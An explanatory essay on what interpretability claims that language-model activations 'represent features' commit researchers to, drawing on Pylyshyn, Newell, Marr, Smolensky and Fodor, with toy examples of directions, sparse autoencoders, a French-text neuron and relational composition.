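# What claims that neural networks represent features presuppose about levels of representation

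## What it means to say that a network represents a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how the internal workings of trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns, so the makers of a language model that can answer in French have to discover afterwards how it does so. Researchers describe what they find in terms of *features* and *circuits*. They say that some part of a network represents French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment, and that connected groups of such parts carry out a computation.

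The claim that a network represents a feature can be modest in one sense of "represents" and very strong in another. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about what makes an internal state of a system a representation.

### Activations, directions and the researchers' tools

A language model splits text into short pieces, or tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. Every layer of the network computes new lists from the old ones, and these lists are the network's activations. Real ones often run to thousands of entries. Suppose that this one has three, each the output of one neuron, and that at some token the activation is

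h = (2, 1, 0).

A direction is another list of the same length, which gives the proportions in which the entries rise and fall together. Take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a direction of length 1. To measure how far h extends along v, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

v · h = (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 2.0.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a direction can represent a concept and that the projection of an activation onto that direction approximately measures how strongly the feature is present. This projection is the feature value. Suppose a researcher finds that the feature value for a direction v is high on French sentences and near zero on everything else, and labels v "French text". The example is invented, but the procedure is standard.

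The researcher could have found v with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. To train one, the researcher would collect activations from texts labeled French or not French, fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups, and take those weights as the direction v.

A sparse autoencoder needs no sorted texts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering models from one language to another, sets it out in two equations, here in simpler letters:

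f = ReLU(Ex + a), x̂ = Df + b.

Here x is the activation, f is a much longer list of coefficients, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. Training pulls the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping most of the coefficients at zero. If the dictionary holds v and also u = (0.8, −0.6, 0), then h is 2.0 v + 1.0 u. This toy sum is exact, but in a real model the decomposition is approximate, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a coefficient is large and writes a label. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way, including one for Hebrew text.

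Researchers use probes and dictionaries to observe a network's internal states, but in an intervention they change a state and track what happens downstream. Subtracting 2.0 v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose value along v is zero, while adding more of v strengthens the feature. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) describes a version for real languages, in which one computes each dictionary feature's average activation on English sentences and on their translations into, say, French, then directly changes the few features whose averages differ most. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses similar steering and also checks whether the same features can identify the language of a passage.

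A circuit is a set of connected network parts that, on the researcher's account, carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. In the example, a circuit could consist of an earlier component that adds a multiple of v to the activation at words like "dans" and "est", and a later neuron that computes ReLU(v · h − 1) and raises the scores of French words as candidates for the next token. The later neuron outputs 1.0 for h. After the researcher subtracts 2.0 v from h, the neuron outputs 0 and no longer raises those scores.

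*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a real counterpart to the French-text feature. Researchers probed language models on Europarl sentences in several languages and found single neurons that were active almost exclusively on French. They then held such a neuron's output at zero. In a model with 70 million parameters, this raised the average prediction loss on French sequences by 8 per cent and barely affected other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about forty times as many neurons, the loss on French rose by only 0.2 per cent.

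### Six things that "feature" can mean

The tools are more settled than the vocabulary. At least six uses of "feature" are current:

- A neuron. Early work on image classifiers treated single units as features, such as a unit for red or for vertical edges.
- A direction in activation space. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this definition, with the condition that the direction match an interpretable concept.
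- An element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *LangFIR* uses the word this way, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who catalogue the usages, call it the dominant one.
- A node in a circuit. Joshi and colleagues trace this use to work on sparse feature circuits, where the nodes are parts with a causal role in some behaviour.
- A property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mostly write this way: their examples are the colour red, a left-facing curve and a dog's snout.
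- A computational primitive, that is, a basic unit of the network's own computation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, come close to it when they define features as units of representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors.

In a layer of three neurons, each neuron is a direction, such as (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), so treating features as neurons is a special case of treating them as directions. Researchers moved from neurons to directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explained this by superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions, and when each feature occurred rarely enough, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. That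 large language models do the same is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise for other reasons.

Dictionary elements are more troublesome because the same activation can be decomposed in different ways. The activation h equals 2.0 v + 1.0 u, but it also equals 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0). Both sums are exact and have two terms, so nothing in h itself favours one over the other. The same holds at scale, where *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls sparse-autoencoder features underdetermined as mechanisms. What looked like one feature may also split into several narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that splitting is a defect only if a network has exactly one correct decomposition, which biologists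 do not assume about organisms. That seems right, but anyone who accepts it should say which decomposition they have in mind when they talk about *the* French feature of a network.

Researchers also disagree about whether a feature must have causal effects. If we delete the later neuron from the example and nothing else in the network depends on v, the value along v is still 2.0 on French text. Joshi and colleagues would still call v a feature, because they count any subspace of the representation space as a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues would not, because their definition requires that a feature's activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to its presence or expression. They also warn that, even when this test succeeds, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the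 only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of that representation.

Researchers also disagree about whether a feature must be something people can understand. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as humanly interpretable properties but decided against it because a protein-folding network might detect a chemical structure that no chemist has yet understood. They thought "any function of the input" was too loose because it would include mixtures like cat-plus-car. They settled, without much conviction, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a network could compute entirely by combining superposed atoms and that many of those atoms might still match no concept a person would recognise.

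### Vehicle and content

Being French is a property of a text, while the other entries on the list (neurons, directions, dictionary elements, circuit nodes and computational primitives) are all inside the network. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, that interpretability researchers switch between these two meanings of "feature" without saying so. He quotes an influential 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, which describes features as "connected by weights", and so inside the network, but elsewhere describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues usually mean the property of the input, yet they also call a curve detector a feature.

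Philosophers of mind standardly distinguish the *vehicle*, the internal state or direction that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. The word "feature" is ambiguous when it is used for both. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. In the French-text example, the vehicle is v (strictly, the state of having a high value along v), and the content, if there is any, is the property of being French text.

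Williams and colleagues restate the argument and conclude that vehicle and content call for separate research. If one model has a French neuron and another has only a direction spread over many neurons, the vehicles differ, but the content may be the same. If a supposed French neuron turns out to respond to anything associated with France, researchers were right about where the vehicle is but wrong about its content.

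The equivocation does very little damage in the mathematics, where Elhage and colleagues write f for a feature of the input and W for the direction that represents it, though their prose sometimes conflates the two. It misleads people when they draw conclusions. It is fairly easy to show that a network has a French feature in the sense of a direction whose value is high on French text. Readers then take "the network has a French feature" to mean that the network represents French, which nobody has yet shown. A reader who replied to Williams's post thought a different ambiguity was harder to keep straight, between features that researchers identify by local statistics and features they identify by their effect on the whole computation. That distinction also matters, but it concerns how to pick out vehicles and leaves open what they represent, if anything.

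### Content that can be wrong

A state has intentional content when it is about something and can therefore be correct or mistaken about it. The possibility of error distinguishes intentional content from correlation. A map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong, whereas smoke from a stage machine is not wrong about anything, even though smoke usually accompanies fire.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that the French neuron also fires outside French text, on French names and other tokens with strong ties to France. When the neuron fires strongly on an English sentence that mentions François Mitterrand, there are three ways to interpret the result. If the neuron's content is "this text is French", the network has made an error. If its content is "this has to do with France", the network is right and the researcher has chosen the wrong label. If the neuron has no content,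 nothing inside the network is right or wrong, and the label only summarizes when the neuron tends to fire. The activations are identical in all three cases. The paper acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that to prove a neuron responds only to French, one would first have to define French.

Williams and colleagues think that explanations that cite features are representational in the full philosophical sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. They acknowledge that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", whatever its role, but presume that researchers chose the word because they have the stronger sense in mind. That guess is reasonable, but it is also the point most open to dispute, because the feature label "French text" can be read in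 at least three ways.

Saying that a network represents a feature can mean that its activations follow a pattern. For example, the activations have a value of about 2.0 along a direction v on French text and mostly do not on other text, and "French text" is shorthand for that regularity.

The label can name a type of state to which the computation responds. The later neuron in the example gives the same output for (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2.5, 0) because it responds only to an activation's value along v, which is 2.0 for both. The label then picks out the class of activations that the circuit treats alike. "Type 17" would work equally well as a label, because the account of how the circuit runs doesn't use what the state means.

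The term can also refer to a state that is about French, in which case the network has made a mistake if the value is 2.0 on the Mitterrand sentence. Cognitive scientists would place the three readings at the physical, symbolic and semantic levels of description, respectively. Which of the three does a researcher need in order to claim that a direction in a language model represents French text?

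## Physical, symbolic and semantic levels of description

Cognitive scientists distinguished the three levels in people and digital computers well before anyone looked for features in language models. Suppose a computer model of an economy makes a wrong forecast. The economists who built it may have left out something that matters, such as oil prices, the program may have had a bug, or the power may have failed during the run. These are different kinds of explanation, and testing the power supply won't show whether the model should have included oil prices. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Zenon Pylyshyn uses a similar case to explain what he calls the tri-level hypothesis, that an intelligent system has a physical (or biological) level of organization, a symbolic (or syntactic) level and a semantic (or knowledge) level. Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, had argued for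 the hypothesis at length in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*.

### Which generalizations belong to which level

Pylyshyn distinguishes three levels because each captures generalizations that the other two miss. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* explains that capturing a generalization means finding laws that hold for the members of a class, so that they also apply to any new system known to belong to that class. Scientists sort things into different classes at each level.

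Descriptions at the physical level use the categories of biology or electronics. For example, people react more slowly after drinking alcohol, and their memory gets worse with age. A psychologist has to explain these changes by looking at the body, because people's beliefs have little to do with them.

The semantic level describes what a system knows, believes or wants. Pylyshyn's example is a poster that offers students money to take part in an experiment. The experimenter can predict that students will turn up, and the prediction holds for any wording with the same meaning. An unlimited number of sentences would work, and they need not share any physical property. They all mean the same thing, or at least lead the reader to the same belief, so a psychologist who described the posters only as patterns of ink would miss the regularity.

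An explanation at the semantic level can refer to something that does not exist. King Arthur's knights did certain things because they were searching for the Holy Grail, and that explains their actions even if there never was a Grail. Philosophers long puzzled over how something that does not exist could help explain what a physical body does.

According to Pylyshyn, cognitive scientists usually explain how a system can act on its beliefs by saying that it contains physical codes, which are described at the symbolic level. Suppose John is married to Mary or to Susan, and he is not married to Susan. It follows that he is married to Mary. This inference has the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", and a machine can carry it out by checking the shapes of the marks, without any information about John. Because the marks are physical and have physical effects, a system that contains them can act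 as its beliefs require, even when those beliefs are about a Grail.

Some questions have answers only at the symbolic level. Pylyshyn asks why a calculator that adds large and small numbers equally fast takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, and why it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1. The answer has to describe the method the calculator uses, including whether its makers stored some results in advance. But if its printing is faint and irregular, the explanation is physical.

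In the 1984 book, Pylyshyn distinguishes describing a regularity from explaining it, and holds that an explanation must relate the regularity to a causal mechanism. He excludes generalizations that would need a homunculus (an intelligent little person inside the model) to make them work, and those that mention only the things represented without indicating the symbolic or physical properties that produce the behaviour. An example of the second kind is the statement that a language model puts an adjective after its noun because French grammar requires it. The model may well follow French grammar, but grammar is a fact about French, and interpretability researchers are trying to find what in the model produces the word order.

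Explanations that appeal to rules and representations must stop at fixed basic operations, which rules and representations do not explain. Pylyshyn calls these operations the system's *functional architecture* and points out that every algorithm presupposes some architecture. In a neural network, the obvious candidates are multiplication, addition and functions such as ReLU.

### Newell's knowledge level

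Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar scheme from engineering. Computer engineers already described their machines at several levels, each with its own medium: voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level and symbolic expressions at the program level. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed one more level immediately above the program, the knowledge level, which Pylyshyn calls the semantic level. Its medium is knowledge, and its only law of behaviour is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

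On this account, an agent's knowledge is whatever an observer has to ascribe to it to predict its behaviour using the principle. Newell does not identify this knowledge with any structure inside the agent. A chess position is a finite arrangement of pieces, but a good player might act on endlessly many facts about it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, or if the bishop moves. No finite structure could list all of these facts. The player instead has an internal symbol system that can work out the relevant ones when they are needed. Newell reserves the word "representation" for such systems, so for him representations exist at the symbolic level and the knowledge they encode belongs to the level above.

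A system can change at one level and stay the same at another. Dietterich uses this fact in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* to distinguish programs that acquire knowledge from programs that only become more efficient. For example, a chess program that learns to find the same moves in half the time has changed only at the symbolic level.

Newell conceded that predictions from knowledge often fail, and called the knowledge level radically incomplete. It is a good guide to whether people can find the bedroom in their own house, but not to whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, because the principle of rationality makes no allowance for forgetting. Sometimes knowledge does not settle the choice. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which door hides a tiger and which hides a rival who would marry her lover. Even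 with a complete account of what she knows, we could not predict which door she points to.

All of this concerns whole agents, and a feature is at most a part of one. Newell allowed for descriptions that mix the levels. Programmers describe one memory as holding certain knowledge and a message as passing that knowledge to another memory, and he thought this useful for designing and analysing systems. But such a description treats a component as if it were a small agent, and he held that symbol-level descriptions must ultimately replace it in any system that someone builds. Interpretability researchers mix the levels in the same way when they say that an early layer informs a later one that the text is French. By Newell's standard, that is acceptable as a summary while they are still working out the mechanism.

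### The byte 01000001

A byte of computer memory has eight binary digits, or bits. At the physical level, the byte 01000001 is a row of eight memory cells, each at a high or a low voltage. An engineer working at this level can explain why a cell that loses its charge changes from 1 to 0.

At the symbolic level the byte is a string on which rules operate. One rule might add 1 in binary, and another might set the third digit from the left to 1. The same rules would work on pencil marks, and a clerk could apply them without knowing what the strings were for. (Philosophers disagree about whether this is already computation without representation, a combination in which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* finds no inconsistency.)

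At the semantic level the byte may be the number 65, since in binary it is 64 + 1. It may also be the letter A, because the standard character code known as ASCII assigns this string to capital A. The rules produce the following results on the two interpretations:

| Rule applied to 01000001 | Resulting string | As a number | As an ASCII character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01000001 | 65 | A |
| Add 1 | 01000010 | 66 | B |
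| Set the third digit to 1 | 01100001 | 97 | a |
| Move every digit one place left | 10000010 | 130 | none |

The byte 01000001 can stand for the number 65 or the letter A. Adding 1 to it gives the next number or the next letter, and changing its third digit to 1 either adds 32 or makes the capital letter lowercase. Both rules make sense under either interpretation, so someone who knew the byte's digits and these two rules completely still couldn't tell whether it stood for 65 or A.

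According to Newell, a data structure represents something because all the procedures that process it, taken together, transform it in ways consistent with an interpretation. This narrows the possible interpretations. If the program also shifts the binary digits of 65 one place to the left, the result is 130, and the numerical interpretation looks better because 130 is twice 65 and ASCII has no character with that code. But the same procedures can still fit more than one interpretation, since the arithmetic is identical whether the number means 65 cents or 65 degrees. If anything decides between these, it lies outside the procedures, perhaps in what the machine is connected to.

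The semantic description is useful because it captures what machines can have in common even when their strings differ. Older IBM mainframes used a different code, EBCDIC, in which capital A is 11000001. An ASCII machine and an EBCDIC machine will both put Adams before Brown in an alphabetical list. The simplest explanation is that both sets of strings stand for letters and both programs sort letters by the alphabet.

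A feature label is an interpretation, like the letter A written beside the byte. In the French example, the later neuron raises the scores of French words. A researcher could write down its full rule and confirm it by intervention without settling whether a high value along v means that the text so far is French or that the next word is likely to be French. Usually both are true, but they can differ after an English sentence that ends "or, as they say in Paris,". If the value along v is high at that point, the state is wrong on the first interpretation and may well be correct on the second, although the rule is the same on both. A researcher who labels the feature "French text" has chosen the first interpretation, and the rule alone does not justify that choice.

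A network is itself a program running on digital chips, so an activation value is already an interpreted string of bits and is not physical in the way that a voltage is. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, the activation value 2.0 is a string with a 1 in the second place and zeros everywhere else. Read as a whole number, the same string would be 1,073,741,824. Interpretability researchers reasonably ignore this step of interpretation and start from the numbers. Bare activation values and weights then belong to the physical level only in the sense that they play the part that voltages play for the byte.

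### Smolensky's level below symbols

The byte is also a poor guide to networks because its digits are either 0 or 1, while a neuron's output can vary continuously. The neuron in the French example outputs 0 for every value along v up to 1, then rises steadily to 0.5 at a value of 1.5 and 1.0 at a value of 2.0. It is unclear where one type of state ends and the next begins.

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that connectionist models, the neural networks of the time, need their own level of analysis, between the symbolic models of cognitive science and models of real neurons. He regarded a connectionist model as a numerical system that changes continuously, and thought that explanations of its behaviour would resemble those of physics more than those of symbolic models. On his account, the model's variables have meanings, but these are finer-grained than the concepts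 people consciously use to describe the task.

A network of this kind might process French using units that respond to an apostrophe after a single letter, to words ending in "-eau" or to an accent over an e, with no single unit for French. "French" would be a pattern across many such units, and the pattern for a contract would differ from the pattern for a nursery rhyme. The network's overall behaviour might seem to follow a rule such as "if the text is French, predict French words", but its computation would consist of many small numerical influences acting at once, any of which the others could outweigh. On an English menu, "purée" and "sautéed" would make the network more likely to predict French words, while "with" and "the" would make it less likely to.

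Features, as researchers now describe them, only partly fit Smolensky's proposal. A direction spread over many neurons can still match an ordinary concept such as French text. But researchers find labels for only some of the directions in a dictionary, and the proposal gives a reason not to expect a label for every direction.

A subsymbolic network can still contain representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), an attack on connectionism, calls this use of "sub-symbolic" misleading because connectionists assign content to the states of their models throughout. It argues that the two camps differ in that only the classical one is committed to a symbolic level, meaning representations with parts that combine as the words of a sentence do. Smolensky's proposal changes which vehicles have content and how finely that content divides the world. One can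 still ask whether a unit that responds to accents represents them.

### Marr's levels

Discussions of levels in language models often use a different set of three, which the neuroscientist David Marr introduced in 1982. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend this framework for studying language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, and retell Marr's example of a cash register. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. For the cash register this is addition, which suits the problem because shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items in. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps take it from one to the other. The register might hold prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying as it goes. The implementational level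 concerns the physical machinery, which could be gears or transistors.

Marr's levels match Pylyshyn's only in part. McClamrock, in *Marr's Three Levels*, treats "computational, algorithmic, implementational" and "semantic, syntactic, physical" as two sets of names for a single distinction (one that he finds misleading in any case). The lower two pairs roughly match, but the top pair does not, because explaining what problem a system solves does not explain what its states are about. Bird flight, another of Marr's examples, shows the difference. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) retell it in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how. The aerodynamic explanation corresponds to Marr's computational level, but a wing is not about lift and cannot be mistaken about it.

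Ku and colleagues describe a similar case in a language model. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. They suggest that this is because "30" is more common than "29" in ordinary text, and the model was trained mainly to predict text. This explanation is at Marr's computational level and does not require knowing what any single activation stands for.

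A description of a task often mentions things in the world, and so specifies some content. Marr's theory of vision, for example, starts from the problem of recovering the shapes of objects from images. But this description applies to the visual system as a whole. It does not specify which internal state is about shape or when that state would be in error, and a claim about a feature must specify both.

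The difference matters for features because Marr's scheme places them at the implementational level. Ku and colleagues put circuits, sparse autoencoders and activation patching (replacing an activation to test what it does) there, next to recordings from single neurons in the brain. At that level researchers ask how representations are physically realized, which assumes that there are representations. Ku and colleagues write, for instance, that language models represent truth values through the geometry of their activations. They rightly insist that correlation is not enough and that researchers must manipulate a pattern to establish its causal role. But a pattern that has effects could be about truth, about something that accompanied truth in the test sentences, or about nothing. Researchers who use only Marr's levels can describe the problem, the procedure and the machinery correctly without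 asking which of these is the case.

### Symbols at one of Marr's levels and networks at another

Marr's scheme is more helpful in the old dispute about whether minds work with symbols. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right. Symbolic systems such as logic and grammar may correctly describe the problems people solve, at Marr's computational level, while neural networks may better explain how people solve them, at his algorithmic level. Their case rests on three abilities that researchers once took as evidence for symbols in the mind: combining known elements in new ways, producing endless new sentences and learning from very few examples. Neural networks now have all three to some degree. About 67 per cent of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data. Another network, after practising on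 many small learning problems, could learn a new formal language from a few examples. These abilities alone therefore no longer show that a system uses symbols internally.

The word "symbolic" can mislead here, because a symbolic system at Marr's computational level is unrelated to Pylyshyn's symbolic level. Griffiths and colleagues warn that using a formalism does not commit anyone to a level. Logic, for example, can characterize a problem, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps by which people reason. Likewise, French grammar may be the right description of what a language model has learned to approximate, even if no state in the model stands for any of its rules.

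The argument by Griffiths and colleagues removes one reason to believe that networks contain symbols, but a network could still have learned to implement a symbolic system. They leave this question to interpretability research, and remark that the success of sparse autoencoders hints at something that is, if not discrete, at least easier to reconcile with symbolic accounts. They add that the question needs philosophical work as well as better tools, since researchers have to decide when one kind of system counts as implementing another.

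Ku and colleagues argue that neural networks blur the line between Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels. The designer of a cash register can describe the procedure for addition separately from the wiring. Nobody can do this for a newly trained network, whose weights both carry out the procedure and are the only record of it. Ku and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks may have components that span both levels.

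This seems right about where interpretability research starts, but it does not make the physical and symbolic levels the same. In the French example, the claim that two different activations are the same type of state for the later neuron goes beyond their values, and an experiment could prove it wrong. The claim also applies only to that neuron. A second neuron that responded only to the first entry of the activation might give different outputs for the two, so a researcher who names a type of state has to say which part of the network it is a type for.

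## Pylyshyn on when something is explicitly represented

A language model that reliably puts French adjectives after their nouns behaves as if it followed a rule, but it may not contain one. In *Rules and Representations*, a conference talk about the influence of the linguist Noam Chomsky, Pylyshyn (1988) complained that cognitive scientists said people had "internalized" rules without settling what would make this true. He agreed with Chomsky that if the best theory of a speaker includes a rule, we should believe that the speaker has the rule. But he thought this belief could amount to anything from a summary of the speaker's behaviour to a very specific claim about the brain.

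### How closely a rule can match a system

The weakest claim is that a set of rules, taken as a whole, fits the behaviour. Suppose one linguist describes a language with 40 rules and another generates exactly the same sentences with 30. If both claim only that their rules fit the behaviour, their claims don't conflict.

Linguists usually claim a little more. They separate the rules for building words from the rules of pronunciation, because the pronunciation rules apply to structures that the word-building rules produce. A still stronger claim is that each rule corresponds to something separate in the speaker. If so, a set of 30 rules and a set of 40 describe different speakers, and finding that people can gain or lose one rule while keeping the rest would be good evidence for the claim. Interpretability researchers have roughly this kind of evidence for single states such as the French neuron,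 since holding it at zero mainly harmed a model's predictions on French.

Pylyshyn reserves the term *explicit encoding* for the strongest claim, that even the parts of a rule and the way they fit together correspond to physical states that cause the behaviour. The rule "an adjective follows its noun" has terms for adjectives, nouns and following. A model that explicitly encoded the rule would have a distinct state for each term, and these states would be related in a way that mirrors the rule's structure. In effect, the rule would be written down inside the model and read while the model produced a sentence. A computer can do this literally, using an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) to read the stored text of a rule and carry it out.

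Different facts would make these claims true, whatever the evidence for them. Pylyshyn insists on this because some philosophers and psychologists had argued that nobody could ever determine which rules a person follows. Two theories can fit all the evidence so far and still describe the system differently, and a claim can be meaningful even if nobody has yet invented an experiment to test it.

### Planets, early vision and Sherlock Holmes

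We can describe the motion of the planets with rules, but no one thinks that the planets represent those rules. Physicists can write the laws of mechanics in Newton's form or in Hamilton's. Both predict the same orbits, so it makes no sense to ask which form the planets use.

Pylyshyn admits that planets are too easy a case, because their laws apply to physical properties and not to representations. His better example is early vision. The image on the retina is flat, and indefinitely many arrangements of objects could have produced it, yet the visual system arrives at one, usually the right one. It behaves as though it assumed that light comes from above and that the distance of a surface mostly changes gradually. The system is built so that it only generates interpretations that fit these assumptions, and nobody believes that it consults a statement of them.

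Sherlock Holmes uses his assumptions when he reasons. He weighs each clue against what he believes about the crime and about criminals, so if he learns that the butler was abroad that night, he will reconsider what he inferred from the muddy boots. Pylyshyn calls this reasoning *cognitively penetrable*, meaning that changes in Holmes's beliefs or goals alter it in a rational and predictable way. By contrast, the assumptions of early vision stay the same whatever the viewer believes about the scene, and no other process uses them.

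Perceived red and perceived yellow mix to give perceived orange, whatever the viewer knows about colour. Pylyshyn's attendance at the conference was also fairly predictable, but he would have stayed at home if he had believed it was cancelled, even if it was not. The test also applies to mental imagery. People who examine a mental image take longer to report a detail the further it lies from the point they are focusing on, and some psychologists thought this was a property of the mind's machinery. The effect disappears when experimenters ask people to imagine a situation in which they believe attention would switch instantly. Pylyshyn concluded that people in the original experiments had been reproducing what they thought would happen if they were looking at a real scene.

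Penetrability is evidence for explicit encoding because a mechanism that can behave in only one way may conform to a rule without representing it. If a difference in belief changes the behaviour, something in the system must encode that belief and combine with whatever encodes the others. Pylyshyn at one point calls penetrability a "necessary but not a sufficient reason" for inferring explicit representations. His argument seems to require that it be sufficient but not necessary, because he later finds explicit representations in the parsing of sentences, which he considers impenetrable.

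To try the test on a language model, a researcher might tell it that the characters in a story speak a dialect of French in which adjectives come first, and see whether its word order changes. If the French neuron kept firing at "François Mitterrand" however clearly the prompt explained that the text was English, it would resemble early vision more than Holmes. Success with a single instruction would be weak evidence, since the model could have a fixed response to that instruction. The behaviour would have to change sensibly with many different pieces of information, including ones that bear on it only indirectly.

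### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm and data structures. This requires the same functional architecture, because an algorithm is a sequence of the architecture's basic operations. Pylyshyn thinks psychologists already care about the difference. If two theories both correctly predict what people answer and how long they take, any psychologist would prefer the one in which the time follows from the number of steps in the process over the one in which it comes from an equation added for that purpose.

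Reaction times are much less useful for studying language models. A transformer, the type of network used in most of these models, does a similar amount of arithmetic for easy and hard tokens, so researchers learn little from timing it unless the model writes out its intermediate steps. Instead, they have to examine its activations or intervene on them. This matters for feature claims because a network trained on French can match the outputs of a grammar without using any of the grammar's steps.

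### The instantiation mapping

To make explicit encoding precise, Pylyshyn defines a mapping, F, from written expressions to physical states of the system. F starts by assigning a state to each basic symbol. For any two expressions P and Q, it must then satisfy

F[P & Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]),

where R is some physical relation. In words, the state for "P and Q" consists of the state for P and the state for Q, standing in the relation R to each other. In a computer, R might be the relation of sitting directly before the other state in memory. P and Q can be complex themselves, so for "(A & B) & C" one applies the rule twice:

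F[(A & B) & C] = R(R(F[A], F[B]), F[C]).

R has to be the same relation both times, or at least work in the same way, because otherwise "and" would not correspond to anything in particular. Some details of the notation need not correspond to anything. The font or the left-to-right order of the symbols may or may not matter, and whoever proposes the theory has to specify which details do.

*Connectionism and cognitive architecture* adds the causal condition that the physical properties onto which F maps the structure must be the ones that make the system behave as it does. It compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears on it. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A & B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the mark for A is part of the mark for "A & B". In the network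 only the label has parts, and the labels don't affect how the network behaves, since it would go through the same states if we swapped them.

The same applies to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A direction labeled "French recipe" may be unrelated to the direction for French text, even though its label contains the word "French", and a network could have one without the other. Most feature claims concern only the starting point of F, where F assigns a state to a basic symbol. They leave open whether any R builds complex states out of simpler ones, and R distinguishes Pylyshyn's strong claim from weaker ones.

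Pylyshyn also thought that explicitly encoded symbols have semantic content, even when they are not thoughts. In a note, his examples include "features", markers that track how far a process has got, and the symbols in grammatical rules. He argues that the symbol NP refers to the class of noun phrases and is more than a name for the brain state that encodes it. It may still not count as a thought, because only one narrow system uses it and it never enters into general reasoning.

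This does not settle the matter for interpretability, because F only connects the symbolic level to the physical level. Like the rules for the byte 01000001, F does not specify what the symbols are about, and Pylyshyn assumes that they are about something.

### Ducks and capybaras

Do the activations of a network have the structure that F requires? Adding up features, as a sparse autoencoder does when it reconstructs an activation, isn't enough. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with two animals. Let duck = (1, 0) and capybara = (0, 1). A network that represents a scene by adding its features gets

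duck on capybara: (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)
capybara on duck: (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1).

Every later component receives the same input for both scenes, so none can distinguish them. F has a state for each animal, but there is no relation R that records which one is on top.

Separate slots solve the problem. Let the first two entries stand for the animal on top and the last two for the animal underneath:

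duck on capybara: (1, 0, 0, 1)
capybara on duck: (0, 1, 1, 0).

Wattenberg and Viégas give a general formula for this, r = Ax + By, where x and y are the vectors for the two animals and A and B are matrices, or tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. In the example, A copies a vector into the first two entries and B copies one into the last two. The slots can also share entries. In a space with many dimensions, A and B can map the vectors to directions that barely interfere, and later components can still read out each animal, with an error that grows with the number of slots. A transformer's attention layers, which carry information between tokens, do something similar.

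The formula has the form that Pylyshyn asked for:

F["x on y"] = A F[x] + B F[y].

*Connectionism and cognitive architecture* requires a complex symbol to literally contain its parts, so the activation may still fall short of that paper's standard. The duck's (1, 0) is there in (1, 0, 0, 1), but once A and B have mixed the entries, no separate part of the activation represents the duck. This seems a minor failing if later components recover the duck and respond to it.

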